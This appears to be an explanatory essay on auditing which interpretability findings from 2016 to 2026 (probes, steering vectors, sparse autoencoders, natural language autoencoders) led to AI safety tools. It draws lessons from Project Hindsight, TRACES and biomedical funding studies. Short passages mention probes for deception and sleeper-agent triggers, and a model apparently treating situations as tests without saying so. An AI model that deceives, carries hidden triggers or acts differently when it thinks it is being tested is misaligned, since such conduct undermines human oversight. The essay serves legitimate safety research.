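# Which interpretability findings came to serve AI safety: an audit of 2016 to 2026

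## Interpretability research and its possible safety uses

Interpretability research tries to work out how neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, work inside. Developers train these networks rather than writing their rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the network does well on its training tasks. The resulting system can write code or translate Russian, but its developers mostly do not understand how it does so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), describes both scientific and practical aims for this research. The practical aims include watching AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing their internal workings, and predicting what they will do in untested situations.

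A simpler way to check a model is to read what it writes, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is the usual baseline for interpretability, meaning the simplest method that could do the same job. It takes little effort and is often good enough. But a model can also solve a problem without writing out how, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. The case for looking at a model's internal numbers gets stronger as more of its reasoning goes unwritten.

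### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. An activation is the list of numbers, thousands long in a large model, that the network computes at a given layer while processing a given token. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes in live systems, describes the residual stream as the standard site for such measurements.

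Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, although early researchers hoped that each neuron's output, a single number in the list, would stand for one thing. Directions have turned out to be more useful. If an activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the point's distance along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that some concepts work this way, from a strong version, that all do. A good deal of evidence supports the weak version, but the strong version is false for at least some models.

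Suppose that, in a made-up layer with only three numbers, a request for help breaking into a bank's server produces the activation h = (2, 1, 1), and a request for a soup recipe produces (0.5, 3, −1). Suppose also that researchers have compared many hacking requests with many ordinary ones and found that the two groups differ along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying an activation by that direction number by number and adding the results gives how far the activation lies along it. The hacking request gives 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the soup request gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5. The 3 in the soup request's activation is by far its largest number, but it doesn't affect the result because the direction has a zero in that position.

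### What the research produces

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from activations. For a yes-or-no property its usual form is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a direction, w·h is the sum just worked out, b is a constant, and the function σ (the sigmoid) converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −1, the hacking request scores σ(1), about 0.73, and the soup request scores σ(−1.5), about 0.18. In practice, a computer fits w and b to labeled examples.

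Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear classifier probes for networks that classify images. Their probes used softmax(Wh + b) to classify among many classes, a formula that reduces to the sigmoid for two classes. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network that measure it without changing it.

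Anyone building a probe for a language model also has to choose which layer to read and how to combine the scores for individual tokens into one score for the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested several layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and settled on layer 31 of 80. The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* averages w·h over all tokens, and the system acts if the final score passes a threshold. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, which is one reason they also built more elaborate versions.

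A good score shows that the information is there to read. It does not show that the network uses it. One way to find out is to change the activation and watch the output, and the tool for that is the steering vector, a direction v that researchers add to the activation while the model runs:

h → h + αv.

The number α sets how much of the direction v is added to the activation, and a negative α subtracts it. With v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = −2, the hacking request's activation changes from (2, 1, 1) to (0.8, 1, −0.6), whose component along the hacking direction is zero. The later layers then compute from the altered activation. If the model now responds to the request as if it were harmless, the direction played some part in how the model detected hacking.

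Probes and steering vectors both start from a concept that a researcher has picked. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the concepts without picking them first. Behind it stands the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that only a few are present at a time. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of directions, or features. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the features and f₁, f₂ and so on are their strengths, the SAE's copy of the activation is ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and in the basic version training makes this quantity as small as possible:

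L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. Reducing one term can increase the other. Suppose the dictionary for the three-number layer includes the features (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Using the first at strength 2 and the second at strength 1 gives the copy (1.2, 1, 1.6). Its squared distance from h = (2, 1, 1) is 1, so L = 1 + 3λ. Adding the third feature at strength 1 makes the copy exact, and L = 4λ. The three-feature copy has the lower loss when λ is below 1, and the two-feature copy does when λ is above 1. The formula doesn't measure what a feature means, so someone still has to read the texts on which the feature is active and judge what it stands for.

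In practice, a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) copies of a model's activations are far from exact. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 that used an SAE with 16 million features. When the SAE's copies replaced the true activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

All of these tools describe numbers at one point in the network. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation, and it has no single formula. In the standard example, from 2022, the model has to supply "Mary" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit for this task contains more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, and none of the network's other main type of component. Researchers test a proposed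 circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and checking whether the behaviour persists. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, reports circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that need only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao's team at OpenAI trained the models containing these circuits from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison with an ordinary model is not quite fair.

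The field's newest method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes activations in plain text. It uses two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE, but a few paragraphs of prose replace the list of strengths. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations this way. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The team rewrote the description around a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering worked about half the time, and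 "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. NLA descriptions can also contain false details. For example, a description may name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty, so the team trusted recurring themes more than details.

### Four uses in safety

A monitor is a system that watches a model during training or use and flags or blocks harmful behaviour. Its alarms can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review (UK AI Security Institute, *Technical primer*, 2026).

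Steering, as a safety measure, changes a model's behavior by adding or subtracting a vector, without retraining. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, to see how it would act without that recognition.

Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, from a trained model. A model that has only learned to refuse still contains the knowledge, and a clever prompt may extract it.

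A model audit examines one model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour, before its release or after an incident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently interpreted a situation as a test without stating this.

### The decade in outline

| Year | Findings |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Linear probes on hidden layers |
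| 2017 | Feature visualisation |
| 2020 | Circuits in image networks |
| 2022 | Indirect-object circuit ("Mary and John") |
| 2023 | Modular-addition circuit; steering vectors; sparse autoencoders on a small language model |
| 2024 | Sparse autoencoders on frontier models; transcoders; crosscoders |
| 2025 | Attribution graphs; circuits in sparsely connected models |
| 2026 | Natural language autoencoders |

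Feature visualisation produces images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. The modular-addition circuit belongs to a tiny network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network used a Fourier transform, which researchers recognised only afterwards. Transcoders and crosscoders are related to the SAE. A transcoder reconstructs the activations of the next layer, and a crosscoder can reconstruct those of many layers together. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a particular output.

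### The question for an audit of the field

An audit of this decade has to trace which of 24 well-known findings led to tools in any of the four uses, following rules that let a reader repeat the tracing. It can then compare whether findings from curiosity-driven research saw more or less use than findings from research meant to solve a stated problem.

Two of the largest teams have changed their priorities. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks to work on more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

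One view is that funders should pay for open-ended research, because nobody can identify the important discoveries in advance and deep understanding is more likely to hold for future systems that differ from today's. Gao defends this research, calling open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs".

The other view is that funders should pay for work on specific safety problems and judge it by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on present models that stand in for a goal for future ones. Nanda and colleagues argue for this kind of research, saying that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress without such a check, but they would keep part of the field on curiosity-driven work.

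## What earlier audits of research in defence and medicine found

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense traced the research behind its newest weapons and concluded that scientists following their own curiosity, rather than working on a practical problem, had contributed almost nothing. Soon afterwards, a study for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, credited such scientists with about 70 per cent of the key steps behind five inventions. Both agencies got an answer that suited them, which is a good reason to examine how they counted.

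### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department's study, Project Hindsight, covered 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers, most of them from military laboratories, spent about three months on each. They first identified what was new compared with the system it replaced. Then they asked the people responsible for each new component where the idea had come from, interviewed the source they named, and repeated this until they reached the originator.

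The teams counted "events". *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, defines an event as a fairly short period of work that includes conceiving an idea and first showing that it is feasible. The teams documented 710, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found. They classed 91 per cent as technology, such as a new material or a component that performed a new function, and 9 per cent as science, meaning theory or experiments about natural phenomena. In 61 per cent of events the researchers had a particular weapon system in mind, and in another 27 per cent they were trying to meet a general technical need. The remaining 12 per cent were aimed at a commercial product or at basic research, or had no aim that the teams could determine.

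The report also distinguishes directed research, which starts from a stated problem and ends with a report to whoever had the problem, from undirected research, which starts from an observation and ends with a report to other scientists. Sherwin and Isenson (1967), who led the project and summarised it in the journal *Science*, put undirected science at 0.3 per cent of all events, or about two of the 710.

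They wrote that their results gave no reason to doubt the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They added that it seemed to reach engineers mainly as established theory, through handbooks, textbooks and university courses.

### How TRACES reached the opposite result

The IIT Research Institute in Chicago published *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES, for the National Science Foundation in 1968. The study covered magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules). It traced each one back through the research that had made it possible, in some cases to the 1850s. About 70 per cent of the research events it identified were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done to understand something,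 without special regard for its application.

Much of the gap between 0.3 and 70 per cent comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight's teams traced a technology only as far as the development of the predecessor system, or to about 1945 if the predecessor had not used it. For science, they accepted some events from as early as 1935. In the TRACES histories, non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For Polaris, which the Navy received in 1960, that period would be 1930 to 1940. All of it falls before Hindsight's limit for technology, and half falls before the limit for science.

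Suppose a product of 1960 depended on ten events: seven discoveries that scientists made out of curiosity between 1900 and 1934, and three pieces of engineering from the 1950s. A team that traced this history with no time limit would give curiosity-driven research 70 per cent of the credit, while a team that started from 1935 would give it none, though neither would have made a mistake.

There are signs of this problem in Hindsight's own data. Events from directed basic research reached a weapon system about nine years after their conception, while some events from undirected research took 20 years or more. The teams also left out whatever the old and new systems had in common, which is where the older science would mostly have been. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that they had not analysed this common base. Its omission could help explain why Hindsight's events become scarcer more than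 about five years before a system's development. That decline would otherwise be a reasonable defence of the short window, because one would expect the count to still be high at the edge if the window had cut off a busy period.

Hindsight's definition of an event also excluded some of the older science, because it required an originator whom the interviewers could find by asking one person after another. Every missile depends on Newton's laws, but no engineer names Newton as the source of an idea for a gyroscope. *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues, 1965), by the consultants who carried out a pilot study for Hindsight, reported that basic knowledge had too often passed into textbooks by the time anyone used it, and that the innovators usually had no idea whose work they were drawing on. A discovery was therefore less likely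 to be counted if engineers had thoroughly absorbed it. TRACES counted such discoveries as events in their own right.

Hindsight also gave every event the same weight. The final report defends this with the example of the transistor, which would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. This is a fair point about a finished missile, which needs all its parts to work, but a less convincing guide to funding, since engineers could probably have found substitutes for many of the smaller improvements more easily than for the transistor. In the pilot study, only 11 of the 87 events were research, and the rest were development. But Bastress and colleagues thought just two of the several hundred ideas they examined were major breakthroughs, the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube for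 studying hot gases, and both were research.

The choice of innovations also affected the results. Hindsight's sample was mostly improved versions of things the armed forces already had. Its simplest case, a howitzer lighter than the previous model and with about 40 per cent more range, needed five to seven events, among them better steel and a way of welding aluminium. The second version of Minuteman needed about 50 advances over the first. TRACES studied products that were closer to being new in kind, such as the contraceptive pill, and these are likely to be more closely tied to the science behind them. Both results can therefore be right, because Hindsight is the better guide to how engineers improve an existing type of machine within 20 years and TRACES is the better guide to where new types come from.

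### The same dispute in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, thought Hindsight's approach was a poor basis for health policy and carried out their own study. For *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they asked physicians to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years or so. The list included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, and without Hindsight's time limit, they worked back through the literature and selected 529 articles essential to those advances.

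Comroe and Dripps found that 41 per cent of the key articles reported work that had no clinical aim when the researchers did it, which is the relevant figure for whether research done out of curiosity proves useful. They also classed about 62 per cent as basic research, by which they meant research that tried to find the mechanism behind an effect. A doctor studying why a patient's blood pressure rose could be doing basic research in this sense with an entirely clinical purpose, so people are wrong to quote the 62 per cent, as they often do, as the share of work with no clinical aim.

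Twenty-seven years later, the British researchers Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tested the claim in another specialty. In *Basic research and health*, they analysed the bibliographic details of the papers that underpinned five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. After a time lag of about 17 years, between 2 and 21 per cent of that research was basic, depending on the advance. They noted that this conflicted with the earlier result.

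Comroe and Dripps could still be right about heart surgery despite the disagreement. Newborn intensive care is a different specialty, and 17 years is much shorter than the histories they had followed. But their method has a weakness that a bibliographic analysis partly avoids. It relied on experts' judgement to choose 529 key articles from thousands, and those experts knew which discoveries had become famous. Another panel might have chosen different articles, and there would be no obvious way to tell which list was better.

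### Counting the research that nobody used

A more basic limitation of all the studies so far is that they start from a success and look for its origins. They therefore measure what share of useful research was curiosity-driven, while a funder wants to know what share of curiosity-driven research turns out to be useful.

Consider a made-up agency that pays for 900 directed projects and 100 undirected ones, and suppose that a tenth of each kind leads to something useful. Anyone tracing the 100 successes backwards will find that 90 came from directed research and 10 from undirected research. That looks like a ninefold advantage for directed research, when the two kinds have exactly the same chance of success. In general,

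(used directed projects) / (used undirected projects) = (N_d × r_d) / (N_u × r_u),

where N_d and N_u are the numbers of projects of each kind and r_d and r_u are the fractions that found a use. Tracing backwards gives the ratio on the left. To learn whether r_d is larger than r_u, one also needs to know how many projects there were, including all the failures. Bastress and colleagues stated plainly that they had gathered no control sample of unused or failed research.

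Getting those numbers requires starting with a complete list of projects and following them forwards. Li, Azoulay and Sampat did this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) for more than 365,000 grants awarded over 27 years by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. About 10 per cent of the grants produced a patent directly, and about 30 per cent produced an article that a patent later cited.

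Basic and applied grants did not differ significantly in how often they helped to produce patents, according to MIT's announcement of the study, *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017). When the team instead compared disease-directed grants with the others, about 35 per cent of the disease-directed grants had helped to produce patents, against about 30 per cent of the rest. These figures must include indirect links, because the direct rate is much lower. With this many grants, a gap of five percentage points is unlikely to be chance, so research with a stated medical target may have a modest advantage, though a far smaller one than Hindsight suggested. However, even the NIH's most basic grants come from an agency whose purpose is health, so they may be less open-ended than what TRACES called non-mission research.

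Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed a much larger body of research. Their study, which appears under the names of Jones and Ahmadpoor (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, covered 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles, and measured how many citations separate each article from the nearest patent. If a patent cites an article directly, the article's distance D is 1. For any other article,

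D = 1 + the smallest D among the articles that cite it.

For example, a pure mathematics article has a distance of 2 if no patent cites it directly but a patent cites a computer science article that cites it. About 80 per cent of articles with at least one citation were connected to a patent through a chain of citations, and 61 per cent of patents were connected to an article in the same way. The distance was typically between 2 and 4. The average gap between a patent and an article it cited directly was 6.7 years, and the gap rose to almost 20 years for more distant articles.

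These results show that most basic science is linked to invention, but a chain of citations is weak evidence that the invention needed the science. The inventor may not have read the article two steps back, and patents cite earlier work largely to mark out what is legally new. Jones and Ahmadpoor also didn't sort articles by their authors' aims. They found that the articles and patents closest to the boundary between the two had unusually high impact in their own domains, which suggests that useful research and good science often go together.

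How much weight to put on patents depends on the field. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the concern that research on innovation relies heavily on them. Of the 15 most relevant articles in one leading journal since 2010, 11 used patent data. Pierre Azoulay, who co-wrote the NIH study, answered this kind of concern for his own field by saying that it was hard to think of a biomedical innovation without a patent. In software, by contrast, a company can run a monitor on its own model for years without patenting anything. A citation study of interpretability has a similar gap, since researchers can cite a finding without anyone putting it to use.

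### Funding people and seeking two goals at once

The studies of weapons and patents compare kinds of project, but how long a funder waits for results and how it responds to failed experiments may matter as much. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chooses people, supports them for several years and tolerates early failure. The NIH grants in the comparison had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal.

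The team studied 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995, and followed their work until 2006. Because these scientists were already well regarded, the team weighted a control group to resemble them in past achievement, then compared how each group's output changed over time. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the controls and moved into new lines of research more often. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

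This is better evidence about cause than anything in Hindsight or TRACES, but it concerns a different outcome. A high-impact paper is one that other scientists cite often, and it may or may not help a patient. Weighting also can't correct for qualities that the institute's selectors noticed but the records don't show. The result supports patience in funding, but it provides little evidence about whether funders who are patient should also prefer projects without a practical goal.

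It may be a mistake to make funders choose between understanding and use. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes argued against the idea that basic and applied research are opposites. He traced that idea to Vannevar Bush's influential 1945 report on American science policy. Stokes asked separately whether a piece of research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it.

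| | No thought of use | Inspired by use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur on microbes |
| Does not seek it | (Stokes gave this group no scientist's name) | Thomas Edison on electric lighting |

Pasteur wanted to understand what microbes were and also to stop them spoiling drinks and killing people. Stokes did not claim that everybody should work this way, and *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* makes clear that he never recommended that governments favour such work over other kinds. A project can also change category over time. *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a review of Stokes's book on the web forum LessWrong, reports that research on the transistor moved rapidly back and forth between basic and applied.

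The earlier audits classified research with both practical and theoretical aims in incompatible ways. Take a chemist who studies how rocket fuel burns, partly because missile designers need to know and partly to understand combustion. This work is directed research under Hindsight's definitions. Comroe and Dripps would have called a similar medical study basic, because it looks for a mechanism. The audits therefore disagree partly because they label research differently, and that part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same histories.

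### Lessons for the design of an audit

To compare exploratory and goal-directed research, an audit has to trace forwards from a list of findings that includes the ones nobody used. Tracing backwards from working tools is still useful because it can turn up earlier findings that the list left out. Tracing forwards can still miss the failures. Bastress and colleagues traced some of their events forwards, but they kept an event only after confirming that it had contributed to a weapon. A list of well-known interpretability findings has a milder version of this problem, since some of them may be well known because somebody used them.

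An audit should fix its window before tracing starts and report the window's length with the result. An interpretability finding from 2016 has had ten years to reach a product, while one from 2025 has had little more than one. If AI research took as long to reach use as the research behind Cold War weapons, which was nine years for directed basic research and 20 or more for some undirected research, a ten-year audit would miss much of what exploratory work will eventually contribute. AI companies adopt new methods far faster, so the bias is probably smaller, but it would still undercount exploratory work. A poor result for exploratory findings would therefore be weaker evidence than a good one.

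People who classify the origin of a finding should, as far as possible, not know how it was later used. Hindsight's interviewers asked people about their motives years after the work had gone into a weapon, when they might naturally have remembered the weapon as their aim from the start. Very few researchers recalled any delay in getting money, and the final report's author suspected that selective recall might be the reason. It is hard to find classifiers who don't know what became of famous findings, so the nearest substitute is to rely on the aims that researchers stated when they published, and to decide in advance how to classify work with two aims.

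## Rules for tracing a finding to a use

The audit has five steps. The auditor fixes the list of findings, classifies each finding's origin from the text its authors published at the time, looks for the highest documented level of use, grades the link between the finding and the tool, and asks whether a simpler method would have worked as well. The auditor classifies origins before looking for uses so that a finding's later success influences the classification less.

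### Choosing the findings

The audit uses prominent findings because a small random sample of papers could easily contain nothing to trace. If one paper in fifty led to a safety tool, for example, a random sample of 24 would include no such paper about 62 per cent of the time. The audit includes several findings for each of the four safety uses, along with seven famous ones that don't obviously fit any of them. Estimating how often interpretability research becomes useful would require a random sample.

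| Group | Finding | Year | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Probes on hidden layers | 2016 | Small classifiers that read a property from one layer |
| Monitors | Label-free truth probes | 2022 | Probes that look for truth without labelled examples |
| Monitors | Probes for deception and sleeper agents | 2024–25 | Probes for lying, and for hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off |
| Monitors | Probes for high-stakes conversations | 2025 | Probes for conversations that could lead to serious harm |
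| Steering | Activation addition | 2023 | Steering vectors from a pair of prompts |
| Steering | Representation engineering | 2023 | Reading and changing concepts such as honesty in activations |
| Steering | Circuit breakers | 2024 | Training that disrupts activations when a model starts to produce harmful text |
| Steering | Persona vectors | 2025 | Directions for character traits such as flattery |
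| Steering | Assistant axis | 2026 | A direction for how closely a model keeps to its assistant role |
| Unlearning | Causal tracing with ROME | 2022 | Locating a fact inside a model, then editing it |
| Unlearning | RMU | 2024 | Training that scrambles activations on dangerous topics |
| Unlearning | Unlearning through SAE features | 2024 | Suppressing the features for a dangerous topic |
| Model audits | SAEs on language models | 2023 | Learned dictionaries of features |
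| Model audits | Attribution graphs | 2025 | Maps of the features behind one output |
| Model audits | Misaligned-persona features | 2025 | SAE features linked to a model acting like a bad character |
| Model audits | Activation oracles | 2025 | Language models that answer questions about activations |
| Model audits | NLAs | 2026 | Descriptions of activations in plain text |
| Others | Feature visualisation | 2017 | Images that strongly activate part of a network |
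| Others | Concept activation vectors (TCAV) | 2017 | A test of how much a concept such as stripes affects a classification |
| Others | Curve circuits | 2020 | Connected parts of an image network that detect curves |
| Others | Superposition in toy models | 2022 | Tiny networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions |
| Others | Induction heads | 2022 | Attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text |
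| Others | Indirect-object circuit | 2022 | The "Mary and John" circuit |
| Others | Modular-addition circuit | 2023 | The clock-arithmetic circuit |

The findings on this list were chosen for their prominence and to cover the four uses, so the list can't show how often findings in general become useful. Even the comparison between exploratory and goal-directed work depends on which findings were included. Adding ten more circuits like the last few in the table would probably lower the share of exploratory findings in use, and removing those last few would probably raise it.

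A finding's group shows which use it bears on, whether or not anyone has put it to that use. For example, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, judged that their own probes did not perform well enough to serve as a robust defence. The list counts deception probes and sleeper-agent probes as one finding, although they come from two teams. Counting them separately would be just as reasonable.

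### Classifying the origin

A finding's origin is exploratory if its authors said they aimed to understand something and named no safety task as the goal. It is goal-directed if they set out to solve a named practical or safety problem. It is mixed if they began with open exploration and adopted a task before publication, or if accounts of the origin conflict.

The audit relies on papers rather than interviews to classify findings as exploratory, goal-directed or mixed. A paper's wording stays the same however famous the finding becomes, and any reader can check it, whereas interviews rely on memory, as Project Hindsight did. Interviews would give fuller histories, because authors usually write a paper's introduction after they know their results and may leave out the false starts. A later account by people who took part can change an exploratory or goal-directed classification to mixed,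 but it can't turn one into the other.

A paper is goal-directed only if its authors name a problem and test their method on it. A general remark about the importance of safety isn't enough. Alain and Bengio wanted to understand what each layer of a network contributes, and they named no safety task, so their probes have an exploratory origin. They did show that probes can help diagnose faults, such as a 128-layer network that ignored its first 63 layers, but they did so to illustrate what probes reveal.

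*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) is goal-directed because it started from a problem. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to please human raters may make mistakes the raters can't detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues built a probe to find out what a model internally treats as true, then tested the probe with prompts meant to mislead the model. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) is also goal-directed because it described the reliable control of language models as a pressing open problem and offered a way to achieve it.

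*Representation Engineering* (2023) is harder to classify. Zou, Phan and colleagues took their approach from cognitive neuroscience and wanted to understand how networks represent concepts such as emotion. But they also named honesty and power-seeking as problems the approach should help with, and ran experiments on both, so the paper counts as goal-directed.

The assistant axis is a mixed case. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the project started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", and the team spent a month or two trying things before it noticed the axis. The team asked only later whether holding a model near the assistant end would make it harder to manipulate. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this as a way to reduce harmful responses. The essay came out before the paper, so the paper's reception did not influence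 the essay's account.

### Finding the highest level of use

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety use | Researchers describe a circuit, and nobody applies it to a safety problem |
| 1 | Research demonstration | A probe detects lies in an experiment |
| 2 | Use on a model that a company has released or is about to release | Auditors steer a model during testing before its release |
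| 3 | Continuous use in a deployed product | A probe screens requests to a public chatbot |

Testing a finding on a released model is not enough for level 2; someone must have used the finding to decide something about a model's release or use, or to change the version that people use. Researchers run many of their experiments on released models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so counting these tests would put a large share of recent papers at level 2 without affecting anybody. The high-stakes probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested on Llama therefore reach level 1 based on that test.

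One documented case is enough to establish a level. The audit doesn't average over all attempts because nobody records the failures, though an average might be fairer to findings that many people tried without success. Company documents count as evidence alongside papers, because outsiders rarely know what runs inside a product. Companies may also keep a monitor secret to stop attackers from studying it, so every level is a minimum. The search for uses ends in early December 2026.

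A high level doesn't prove that a finding did any good. A monitor at level 3 may catch very little, while a single audit at level 2 could stop a dangerous release.

### Grading the lineage

Lineage is the documented chain from a finding to a tool. It is direct if the tool uses the finding itself, and indirect if the tool uses a descendant. Activation addition, for instance, runs a model on two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", records the activations h₊ and h₋ at one layer, and uses the difference

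v = h₊ − h₋

as the steering vector. A tool that computes its vector in this way has a direct link to activation addition. If its makers had developed a different way of computing the vector from activation addition, the link would be indirect.

An indirect link counts only if the later researchers state that they built on the earlier work. A citation alone is not enough, because researchers cite work for many reasons. Zou and colleagues' paper on representation engineering cites five items on the list of 24: linear probes, label-free truth probes, activation addition, induction heads and the indirect-object circuit. If citations were enough, all five would be credited with anything that came of representation engineering. But the paper cites induction heads and the indirect-object circuit in a passage arguing that circuits are unlikely ever to explain a whole network. Requiring a statement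 takes longer than accepting any citation, and it misses more real links.

### Comparing the tool with a baseline

Last, the auditor asks how well the simplest available method would have done the same job. The auditor looks for a published comparison and leaves the question open if there is none, because even a sensible guess is hard for readers to check.

Even a published comparison can be hard to reduce to a yes or no. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with language models that read the conversation and judged its stakes. With each detector set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55 per cent. But the probe needed only about a millionth of the computing, because it reused activations that the chatbot had already produced. For a company that wants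 to check every conversation, the probe may be the only practical option.

The baseline for an elaborate interpretability method can be a simpler interpretability method. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the essay appeared, Nanda said that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The audit has to record which job a finding did, because a finding may beat the baseline at one job and lose at another.

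### Practice case: entity recognition

Two findings from outside the sample illustrate the steps. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind supervised the projects behind them and described both projects' histories in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team calls these histories "stylised", so the events were presumably less tidy.

In the first project, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then applied an SAE to the activation at the end of each name and gave every feature the score

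s = f_unknown − f_known,

where f_unknown and f_known are the fractions of unknown and known entities on which the feature was active. A feature that was active on 90 per cent of the unknown entities and 5 per cent of the known ones would score 0.85. The team wanted features that worked for all four types of entity, so it ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types. The best feature for unknown entities responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", which doesn't exist.

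The team then steered the models with these features. The smaller model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities when the unknown-entity feature was added, and could even decline to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-entity feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, but reduced total refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

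The origin of this finding is mixed, because the paper and the supervisors' essay give different accounts of what guided the research. Ferrando and colleagues described hallucination, in which a model states false things fluently, as a widespread problem that is hard to solve because its causes are poorly understood. This suggests a goal-directed origin. But the supervisors list the project as exploratory. They say the researchers were studying hallucination with SAEs, found the features by accident, and chose the steering test afterwards. This is fairly credible, because the supervisors favour research that starts from a task and had little reason to make up an accident. The two accounts can both be true, since people working on one problem often find something else. A reader could also defend classifying the origin as exploratory, because the paper explains hallucination more than it tries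 to reduce it.

The steering tests are research demonstrations, so the paper and the essay together support level 1. The lineage is direct because the researchers used the features themselves.

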